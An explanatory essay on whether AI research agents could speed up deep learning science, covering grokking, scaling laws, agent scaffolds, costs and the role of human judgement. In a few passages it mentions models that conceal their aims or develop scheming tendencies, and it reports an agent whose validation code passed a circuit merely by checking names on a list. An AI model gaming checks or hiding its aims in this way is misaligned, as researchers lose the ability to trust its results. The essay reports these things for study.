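# Can AI Research Agents Speed Up the Science of Deep Learning?

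## Deep learning science and AI research agents

Deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, trains neural networks to do tasks by learning from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to improve the network's answers on the examples. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those answers are, and each step moves the weights in a direction that should lower it. A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights, so changing only the seed repeats the experiment with different random choices.

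Engineers know every line of the procedure that trains a neural network, but they can rarely say in advance what it will produce. Deep learning science aims to explain and predict how neural networks train, what they learn and how well they generalise to examples outside their training set. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a science is taking shape. They want it to make numerical predictions that an experiment could refute, and to make them about coarse averages, since tracking billions of separate weights is hopeless. They call this science learning mechanics and compare it to physics, while they compare mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to find the mechanisms inside, to biology.

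Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, used the phrase "science of deep learning" some years earlier and more loosely. In their version, a researcher picks a puzzling behaviour, works out when it appears, forms a hypothesis and tests it in several ways. The hypothesis can be in plain words, provided two people could agree on an experiment that would count for or against it. These researchers include interpretability in the field and prioritise questions by their relevance to safety. They give low priority to why one optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights) beats another, a question that Simon and colleagues include among their ten open problems.

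Much of the work on neural networks aims instead for a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed test for ranking systems. For example, an engineer with a model to finish tries several learning rates and keeps the best, while a scientist notices that the best rate drops as networks get wider and asks why. That question led theorists to a way of scaling a network's settings with its width that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so a team can now tune a small model and use the same rate for a large one. Simon and colleagues welcome practical results like this, but they advise newcomers not to force them, because an engineering result tacked on to a scientific paper usually dilutes the science.

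### Grokking and scaling laws

A phenomenon is a regular, repeatable behaviour of neural networks that calls for an explanation. One example is grokking, a network's sudden improvement on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and start again, so 50 + 60 gives 13. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and had to predict the other half. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made almost no progress until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network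 had only memorised its training examples. The network had only about 400,000 weights, and one graphics processor (GPU) is enough to repeat the experiment.

Scaling laws matter most at the other end of the field, in large language models. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A N^(−a) + B D^(−b)

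Here L is the loss on text that the model did not train on, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training data, usually in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. For example, if a were 0.3, making the model ten times larger would halve the model-size term.

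Researchers estimate the five constants from small training runs and use the formula to forecast a large one. The forecasts work well within a family of similar models, but nobody knows why. Simon and colleagues review several candidate explanations, most of which trace the exponents to structure in the data. They conclude that none can yet predict the exponents beforehand in realistic settings.

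### Why alignment researchers want this knowledge

A model could pass every test after training and still act differently later, because it meets situations unlike its training or, in the worst case, because it is concealing its aims. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore calls for a theory that works during training. Such a theory might forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, or which learning-rate schedule pushes it towards harmful behaviour, early enough for someone to intervene. Training data alone doesn't determine what a network learns, since infinitely many functions fit the same examples and can differ on other inputs. The result also depends on the network's inductive biases, which come from its architecture, its optimiser and the order of its data, and the agenda asks which of these favour helpful behaviour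 over deceptive behaviour. Theory might also fill gaps in present safety methods. Some proofs about debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, hold only if training has converged far enough, and learning theory might help to check whether it has. Interpretability relies on assumptions, such as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and Simon and colleagues hope to work out when those assumptions hold.

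The pace matters because a theory of how deception arises in training will be much less useful if researchers find it only after they have built a deceptive model. Some alignment researchers think understanding is already falling behind, partly because reviewers ask for tables of benchmark scores and researchers supply them. Simon and colleagues expect their ten open problems to be solved within a decade. That is slow for people who expect AI systems to take over much of AI research soon, so they have an obvious reason to ask whether the same systems could speed up the science.

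### What a research agent is

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to do next. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The rest comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning code, includes a scaffold with five parts, adapted from a design by the evaluation group METR, and one turn of the loop goes through them roughly like this:

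1. The prompter assembles the text for the model: the task, the instructions and the history so far.
2. The generator sends that text to the model and reads the reply.
3. The discriminator checks the reply, or picks one of several.
4. The actor carries out the command in the reply, such as running a training script, and captures the output.
5. The toolkit, which defines the tools that the model may use, stays in the background throughout.

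The output joins the history, the prompter sends the longer text back, and the next turn begins.

Long projects also need an experiment log. A model can take in only so much text at once (200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in that test), and days of experiments can produce far more, so the agent needs a written record to check what it has already tried. It also has to choose which experiments to run, because it can propose far more than its budget allows, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out. In *ResearchGym* (2026), another test, an agent with one GPU works in a loop until it submits its work or uses up $10 of model time or 12 hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger budget of six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for GPUs. They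 also had a Linux machine and the open web, and could hand work to subagents, keep a log and see how much money and time remained.

### One research cycle

One small question about grokking is whether stronger weight decay shortens the delay between memorising and generalising. Weight decay is a hyperparameter that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Several groups have worked on this question, so their papers can together illustrate one research cycle. The steps where someone could say beforehand what a correct result looks like are execution, and the rest are judgement.

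1. Choose the question (judgement). The delay has several rival explanations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) lists the growth of the weights, the scale of the starting weights, unstable optimisers and a late change in how the network learns. Somebody has to bet that weight decay is worth the time.
2. Turn it into a claim that could fail (judgement). Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, reason that the network first memorises using large weights, and that weight decay then shrinks them until a solution with smaller weights, the general rule, takes over. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, so the delay should be roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Ten times the weight decay should mean about a tenth of the delay.
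3. Design the experiment (mostly judgement). They chose addition modulo 97, eight strengths of weight decay and ten seeds for each. A network had memorised when it got 99% of its training examples right, and had generalised when it reached 99% on the rest.
4. Write the training code and get it to run (execution).
5. Train the eighty networks and record their accuracy (execution).
6. Tabulate the results (execution).

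| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average training steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

The remaining step, interpretation, also takes judgement and is harder than it looks. Stronger weight decay clearly helps between 0.1 and 1.0 and hinders beyond that, but the tenfold increase cut the number of steps only sixfold. Truong and colleagues write that changes in the size of the weights fully explain the shortfall, but by their own formula and figures, those changes would lower the expected reduction only from tenfold to about eight and a half. A more likely cause is that the table's last column counts steps from the start of training, so it includes the time the network spent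 memorising. The paper also reports adjusted times, and working back from those gives a delay of roughly 12,100 steps at 0.1 and 1,000 at 1.0. That twelvefold fall is closer to the simple prediction of tenfold than the sixfold fall in the raw table.

Other work supports this. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, measured the delay from memorisation, using twelve seeds per setting, and found it almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay (the fitted exponent was −0.95, where −1 would be exact). Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the same dependence for simpler, linear models and also observed it in modular addition.

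The zeros at the top of the table cannot show that weak weight decay prevents grokking, because the runs may have been too short. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, a network at 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps, and these runs had 15,000. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, although *Probability-Signature Dynamics* credits their paper with showing that weight decay was essential. So a seemingly minor cutoff in step 3 can determine what readers conclude from a table.

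Why weight decay has this effect is still partly in dispute. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) tied grokking to the overall size of the weights, but others objected that networks sometimes grok while their weights are growing. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the one behind the table, tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold their overall size fixed. Over the main range tested, the networks generalised at every fixed size, but the wait grew exponentially with that size. Layer normalisation, a common component that weakens the link between the size of the weights and the network's output, altered the effect. The answer to the original question is therefore yes, within a range and for small networks of this kind. The next cycle starts with a judgement about whether to run another round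 of toy arithmetic experiments or spend the time on language models.

People disagree about what would happen if agents took over this cycle. Some think deep learning science is unusually well suited to automation because its experiments are cheap, written in code and easy to check, and every quantity in the systems it studies can be measured. Others think it is hard to automate because progress depends on judging which phenomena matter and what would explain them, and faster experiments do little to help with that. A third view is that agents may well speed up the science but would equally speed up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run.

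## Why deep learning science might suit automation

People who expect agents to speed up deep learning science argue mainly from the nature of its experiments. They make five claims about these experiments, some better supported than others.

Researchers know the equations of training, because people wrote them. A run needs an architecture, a dataset, a loss and an update rule, and in the simplest case the rule is

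new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An ecologist has to infer the rules of a system from its behaviour. In deep learning, as Simon and colleagues put it, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." They think the difficulty is complexity, because so many weights affect one another.

Researchers can also record every weight, gradient and activation (the output of a single unit inside the network) at any step, and compute any statistic from them. One such statistic is sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. For a learning rate of 0.01, this value is 200. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss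 with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. Once s passes 2/η, that factor drops below −1 and every step overshoots by more than the last. Real losses aren't perfect bowls, and the oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near 2/η. Discovering this required no new instrument, since anyone training a network could have computed the sharpness. Why the sharpness climbs is still an open problem for realistic networks.

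A deep learning experiment is entirely code, so an agent that can write and run programs can do all of it. Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because it needs only a model and some computing power, and because a researcher can test a causal claim directly by disabling part of the network and seeing what changes. Laboratory sciences have to build a way to run experiments from code. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) proposes software that would translate configuration files written by scientists and agents into commands for laboratory instruments. Even then, a biologist would have to wait for cells to grow and a materials scientist for a sample to form, however much computing power they had.

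Small runs are cheap and fast, so Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to experiment often. Running the agent can also cost very little. Zhang (2026), in *Deep Researcher Agent*, estimates that training takes up 90–99% of the time in a typical experiment cycle, and the language model isn't needed during training. Zhang's system therefore monitors training with ordinary operating-system commands and calls the model only before and after, which kept the language model's cost to 8–16 cents a day. The system completed more than 500 cycles across four projects in just over a month, with a person stepping in every three to five days. Zhang used it to raise scores, though, and doesn't report that it explained anything.

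Finally, other people can rerun the experiments. Someone with the code, the data, the seed and a rented GPU should get the same number or one very close to it. Simon and colleagues conclude from these advantages that experiments in deep learning are "unusually easy to design, replicate, and interrogate".

### A grokking sweep for $17

The weight-decay experiment in the previous section varied only one thing. Suppose an agent also tests whether the effect depends on how much of the arithmetic table the network trains on. It chooses five strengths of weight decay, five fractions of the table and four seeds, which makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 runs. At five minutes each, they take 500 minutes, or about 8.3 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, they cost about $17. One GPU could finish them overnight, or a hundred GPUs could finish them in five minutes for the same price, because no run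 depends on any other.

Five minutes would be too short for some of these runs, but longer runs are also cheap. Suppose that 15,000 training steps, the length of the runs in the earlier table, take five minutes. Training the ten networks with a weight decay of 0.01 for 150,000 steps instead would take another 8.3 GPU-hours and cost another $17, and would help show whether they only needed more training. An agent could run checks like this by default, even when a busy researcher might skip them.

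Agents could also run more seeds. At a weight decay of 2.0, three networks in ten generalised. If that is the true rate, a researcher who ran only four seeds would have about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of seeing none generalise, and might report that grokking stops at that weight decay. With sixteen seeds, the chance of seeing none generalise falls to about 0.3%, and the full grid costs $67 instead of $17.

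An ablation removes one component and repeats the experiment to find out what it did. An agent could take out layer normalisation, for example, and run the original grid again for another $17.

Agents could also make replication routine. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of working with agents by the interpretability company Goodfire, recommends running several agents on the same question. This would mostly waste effort in software development, but in research the agents tend to try different approaches, and if they reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it.

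Automation could also make null results easier to share. People seldom write up experiments that found nothing, so others repeat them. The agent teams in *AutoScientists* (2026) log failed hypotheses in shared "dead-end registries", and publishing such a registry would take little extra work. Its usefulness would depend on the quality of the experiments, because a bug can produce a null result as easily as a false hypothesis can.

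### Computing power as the new limit

In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) say they believe that agents are bringing about machine-learning research in which computing power, rather than "human researcher bandwidth", limits the rate of discovery. Their system extends Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training script, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves.

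The paper's results show steeply diminishing returns. The first 101 experiments, done overnight, lowered the measure of error from 2.847 to 2.681. The next 2,046, over the rest of a week, lowered it only to 2.608, so each later experiment reduced it on average by about 2% as much as an early one. The figures also warrant caution, because the paper describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 with a technique that requires access to the model's weights, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, does not release.

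*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence for the claim. The researchers' system ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a substitute for the attention mechanism in most language models that needs less compute, and found 105 designs that beat the existing ones in their tests. The number of these designs rose in nearly a straight line with the number of experiments, and the researchers conclude that more compute "translates reliably into more discoveries". An earlier version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, claimed that research was changing from a "human-limited to a computation-scalable process".

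The 105 successful designs may represent far fewer separate discoveries, because many could be variations on the same idea. That would make the straight line less impressive. About 78% of the successful designs found after the 900th experiment were direct modifications of designs from the first 900. The five that Xu and colleagues tested at the largest scale all split the computation into several paths and learn how to mix them.

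Some alignment researchers share this hope. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding the field back, and suggest that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human work into hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, adds that the sheer number of the agents' ideas might make up for their weaker research judgement. Agents also cost much less in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where running an agent's language model cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Goodfire hopes that interpretability will develop its own scaling laws, so that a laboratory could predictably gain understanding by using more compute.

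Most of these people also expect something other than compute to limit the work. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Goodfire says human verification is already the main bottleneck in scaling up its agents' experiments, and Tan says much the same about reviewing and trusting results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on automated alignment research, argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building up institutions. If they are right, compute can replace the hours researchers spend running experiments, but researchers will spend more hours checking the results. Simon and colleagues, whose description of the field supplies most of the optimists' premises, think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expect breakthroughs to come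 from people working with AI.

### Phenomena that appear only in large models

The $17 sweep works because modular arithmetic fits in a tiny network, but some phenomena can't be studied in networks that small. Simon and colleagues give the example that networks with different designs, and even different kinds of training data, come to represent the world in similar ways. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, a trend that became visible only after several years of scaling up.

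Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. If a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, training takes about 400,000 GPU-hours and costs about $800,000 at the same $2 an hour. The hundred-run grid that cost $17 for modular arithmetic would cost about $80 million at this scale.

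Anyone with enough compute to run an open large model can download it and examine its activations, and much interpretability research works this way. But an agent has to retrain the model to find out how weight decay or the order of the data changed what it learned, altering only that one factor. Such questions matter most for a theory of training, and almost no one has the compute to answer them for large models.

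### What a rerun can check

Rerunning an experiment can confirm a number without showing that the researcher has interpreted it correctly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people, using an evaluation agent that reran the code and worked through a checklist. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages, and the figure is higher because projects had to pass each check in all three evaluation runs. Still, this is a poor record for a field whose experiments are supposed to be easy to repeat.

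In one example, an agent had identified a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task inside a network, and had written code to validate it. The code only checked whether the components' names appeared on a list. This is worse than a crash, because anyone who reran the code would get the same worthless pass. Rerunning did help in another project, where the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72. The mismatch led the evaluators to discover that the agent had used only a subset of the examples.

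Results can be hard to interpret even when the code is correct. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent convergence between large models depends heavily on which measure of similarity the researcher chooses. They also warn that most of the quantities one can measure in a network follow no simple law. Being able to measure many quantities therefore helps an agent but also exposes it to false positives. If it tested 1,000 unrelated quantities at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would look significant by chance, and rerunning the same analysis on the same data would reproduce all 50.

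### Do small-scale findings transfer?

Defenders of automation answer the problem of cost by noting that findings from small networks often hold in large ones. Learning rates are the best example, since engineers already tune them on small models and reuse them on big ones. In another example, Chen and colleagues had agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, using runs of about 30 minutes on models with two to seven billion weights. For all ten failures, the chosen method still helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

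Xu and colleagues made a much bigger jump in scale, screening designs at 20 million weights and testing the best five at 1.3 billion, 65 times larger. Four of the five scored higher on average than Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The fifth finished less than a tenth of a point above DeltaNet, the design all five were meant to improve.

Other transfers have failed. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was partly because of how they adapted the method, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to rely on peculiarities of the models and data used to find them.

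Theory gives a reason to expect results from small networks to hold for large ones. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, a small network and a large one are like coarse and fine simulations of the same storm. But nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues also expect the eventual theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and a network of 400,000 weights learning clock arithmetic could easily be one of them.

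Nearly all the evidence for transfer concerns methods, such as a learning rate, a design or a training recipe that still works at a larger size. Explanations are harder to transfer, because a large model can show the same behaviour for a different reason. They therefore have to be checked at scale, which takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues used about 10,000 of their roughly 20,000 GPU-hours on the 1,773 small experiments, or fewer than six hours each. If the rest went on verification, the 150 or so designs that reached that stage took more than 60 GPU-hours each.

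## Why it might depend on human judgement

Deep learning science might still depend on human judgement even if agents could run ten thousand experiments a week and anyone could repeat them. Someone would still have to decide which phenomenon deserves an explanation, which simplified model keeps what matters, which measurement is valid and when an explanation is good enough. If those decisions limit how fast the field advances, faster experiments will mostly produce more results for the same few people to think about.

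Agents improve fastest at tasks that a program can grade, but there is no agreed way to score understanding. Simon and colleagues list seven properties they want a theory of learning to have. The table gives a rough estimate of what a program could check for each property.

| Property | What a program could check | What would still take judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental: follows from first principles | Whether each step of a formal derivation is valid | Which temporary assumptions are acceptable |
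| Mathematical: makes unambiguous quantitative statements | Whether a statement gives a definite number | Whether the quantity matters |
| Predictive: agrees with simple, repeatable measurements | Nearly all of it | Which predictions are worth testing |
| Comprehensive: covers training, representations and final weights in one picture | How many quantities it covers | Which details to leave out |
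| Intuitive: simple, illuminating and satisfying | Little beyond its length | Whether it illuminates anything |
| Useful: supports engineering and safety work | How much tuning it saves | Whether a safety argument can rest on it |
| Humble: explicit about where it breaks down | Whether it fails where it should | Which failures are a fair price for simplicity |

A program could grade an agent's predictions almost completely, but a science of deep learning also needs explanations. Scaling laws already give good forecasts without explaining why they hold. A neural network trained on data from enough past training runs might forecast new runs even better, and its users would understand no more than before. Rewarding an agent only for accurate predictions would not favor a theory over such a network.

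Simon and colleagues tell newcomers to value understanding over record benchmark scores. They consider a useful way of thinking about a whole type of problem generally more valuable than a difficult theorem, and they warn that conferences tend to reward technical complexity. Agents trained on reviewers' scores, an obvious substitute for the missing automatic score, might therefore learn to write complicated papers.

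### Three ways to evaluate research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people judge an idea by whether it improves a measurable quantity such as the loss. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions, including whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks scientists have answered these fairly well because they can test ideas against plenty of data and check each other's mathematics. People can do neither in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, so they evaluate claims by thinking and arguing about them, without results that arrive in time to settle the disagreement.

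Deep learning science is mostly normal science, but the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list cover a wide range. Predicting the exponents of scaling laws is close to "number go up" work, because a theory either gives the right exponents or doesn't. Explaining why the sharpness of the loss climbs during training is normal science. Formally defining a "feature" of a network, or what it means for two networks to have similar representations, is closer to conceptual research. Someone has to propose a definition before experiments can show that it is useless.

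Carlsmith's view gives the optimists some support. He expects empirical alignment research, including interpretability, to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, and he cites the same advantages of access and speed that they do.

One reader of the essay objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had found some sources saying that certain neurotransmitters take about 1 millisecond to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them, and others saying about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both numbers. According to the reader, the shorter figure was the time the chemical took to clear from the gap between cells, and researchers had wrongly assumed that it was being reabsorbed when it was diffusing away. To find that kind of error, someone has to suspect that an experiment isn't measuring what researchers think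 it is.

Carlsmith replied that the three categories concern how people check an idea, not what kind of thinking produced it. Once someone suggests diffusion, an experiment can probably test it. The reader answered that this helps only with the errors an AI points out. If the AI reports that a paper has no conceptual gaps, nobody can easily verify that. Carlsmith thought other sciences would face the same problem, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That may be right, but Carlsmith is conceding that the problem is still open.

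In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that automating it could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

### Measuring grokking

Grokking shows how hard it can be to choose what to measure, even in a tiny network whose every weight is recorded. The best-known measures of what happens inside the network came from first explaining how it worked. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found that it used trigonometric identities. They used that mechanism to define progress measures, which track how far the solution has formed, and applied them to earlier stages of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, recounts that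 the general solution had been growing gradually throughout the long plateau before accuracy on unseen examples rose.

Those measures are easy to interpret because the researchers already knew the mechanism, but they apply only to one kind of task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't require knowing the mechanism and work across many tasks, but are harder to interpret. An agent can compute general-purpose measures like these in bulk, so it matters how misleading they can be.

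Effective rank is one of them. It estimates how many independent directions a matrix of weights really uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

The σs are the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along each direction. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has an effective rank of 10, and one with a single dominant direction has an effective rank near 1. A lower effective rank suggests a simpler solution, so a researcher might record the rank when the network groks and report it as the complexity of the network's solution.

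*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tested whether that reading is valid. Truong, from the group behind the earlier weight-decay table, trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Each run held the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size an unconstrained network reaches when it groks. Training lasted 200,000 steps, long after most of the networks had generalised. The embedding is the matrix that stores a learned list of values for each input number. Truong compared its effective rank at grokking with its effective rank at the end of training.

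At a weight size of 1.00, the rank was about 46 at grokking and 42 at the end. At 1.05, it was about 48 at grokking but only 12 at the end. Someone who stopped at grokking would have judged the two solutions equally complex, although one later became far simpler. The network at 1.00 never quite reached perfect accuracy, which may be why its rank stayed high. Across the addition networks whose rank did fall, the rank at grokking was typically 3.3 times its final value. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. In the small arithmetic networks, the rank settled at least 10,000 steps after grokking, although an earlier study had reported that the two happened together.

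Computing more measures wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake. Truong tried two others based on the same singular values, and both were also too high at grokking. A team of agents that computed all three might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Different kinds of measure give different times for when a network forms its solution. In work that Truong cites, a measure of how well the network's periodic components line up reaches its final level on average about 1,700 steps before grokking, while one based on the shape of the embedding changes about 1,000 steps after it. These studies used different tasks and networks, so the times aren't directly comparable. But even an agent that plotted twenty such measures for one network would need to know which to use. That depends on what counts as having formed a solution, which the curves can't determine.

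Training for longer only partly solves the problem. Some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay stayed at a rank of about 22 well after grokking, then fell to about 4. A researcher who waited for the curve to flatten could have made the same mistake again.

The problem may be less common in practice than this suggests. Truong names no published study whose conclusions it reverses, and says that careful researchers already track these measures throughout training. The audit also gives the optimists some support, because Truong turned the check into a program that agents can now run routinely on other people's training logs. More runs also corrected one of Truong's own mistakes. With only a few weight sizes, the time at which the rank settled in the addition networks seemed to depend closely on weight size, with a correlation of 0.95, but with nine sizes the correlation dropped to 0.29.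 Agents would be good at catching errors like that. But if the extra runs had all stopped at grokking, they would only have measured the wrong rank more precisely, however many there were.

One explanation of grokking clearly did add understanding. Varma and colleagues proposed that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the network, and that weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. From this they predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalising if it was trained further on too few examples, and that some networks would grok only partly. They then observed both effects. A program could have checked those predictions, but someone first had to come up with the idea that the circuits compete.

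### Would more theory help?

Even if agents could write theory papers much faster, that would help only if the papers were useful. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan doubted that existing theory papers are useful. Chan wrote that this kind of theory had so far mainly been used to produce more theory about facts that people already knew. The notable exception was the set of rules for scaling a network's settings with its size, but Chan thought engineers could have found those rules by experiment or with simple toy models. Deep learning engineers had also told Chan that academic theory wasn't useful for language models in practice.

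In reply to a comment, Chan gave more credit to toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Their mathematics is much simpler, yet at least one leading laboratory uses techniques derived from them. If Chan is right, choosing the right thing to model matters far more than how much theory is produced or how sophisticated it is, and agents that produced much more of the usual work would add little.

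Chan partly withdrew the criticism a few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought the scaling rules were one brilliant person's work, but learned from further reading that they came from years of research by several groups, whose predictions had held up in practice. Chan still thinks that a theory explaining why networks generalise is far from established.

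Chan's second post recounts a good example of choosing a simplified model. Theorists often study infinitely wide networks because the mathematics is easier, and they must decide how much to shrink each unit's contribution as the number of units, N, grows. With a factor of 1/√N, training barely moves any single weight, and the network behaves like linear regression on features fixed by its random starting weights. Theorists used this version, the neural tangent kernel, to prove that training converges and to derive limits on the network's errors. With a factor of 1/N, the weights move enough for the network to learn new features.

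A proof checker would accept correct theorems about either version. But ordinary networks do learn features, and even small ones have outperformed their tangent-kernel equivalents. The scaling rules came from a theory that covers both versions and shows which choices preserve feature learning. Experiments showed the tangent kernel's weakness, but someone had to decide that a simplified model must preserve feature learning.

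### People working with AI

Simon and colleagues take an intermediate view, expecting people and agents to make the important discoveries together. This forecast is part of their reply to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make human work on the theory pointless. They argue that theory is already useful and will become more so, and that experts will stay involved through a transitional period. They add that people will need to oversee AI systems, and that a theory people can follow would help.

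Chan found this the weakest of the paper's replies to sceptics, largely because of the disagreement about how useful present theory is. Simon and colleagues expect a transitional period but offer no evidence for it or for how long it might last. The argument from oversight is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable agents become. If only AI systems could follow the theory, people would have to trust it without being able to check it themselves. So people must at least be able to read the theory and judge whether they understand it. But this guarantees them only a modest role, since agents could still make all the discoveries.

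### Can models learn judgement?

Some researchers think models can learn judgement from examples. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and recorded which won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance.

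The system also beat human experts on a smaller test of 45 pairs about language processing. It got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Using only the best expert's answers on each topic would have given 27, so the system's lead over the best experts was slight.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards. The latest large models can make useful predictions without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five of them to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine-learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. It was worse at predicting the size of the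 change. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49), and it underestimated large effects.

Experience improves such predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the records of past experiments and asked it to predict the gains from new ones. Across five research settings, the records raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

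This is good evidence that models can learn to guess which method will score higher, but much weaker evidence that they can judge explanations. Wen, Si and colleagues removed papers about "rethinking" and "understanding" from their data because they don't fit a comparison between methods. The other three studies also use scores as outcomes.

Citations cover explanatory papers as well. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge the potential impact of research. Its judgements carried over to later years and unfamiliar fields. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations reflect fame, prestige and connections more than quality. But the citation-trained model kept its advantage when the papers it compared had similar authors and institutions, which partly answers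 this objection.

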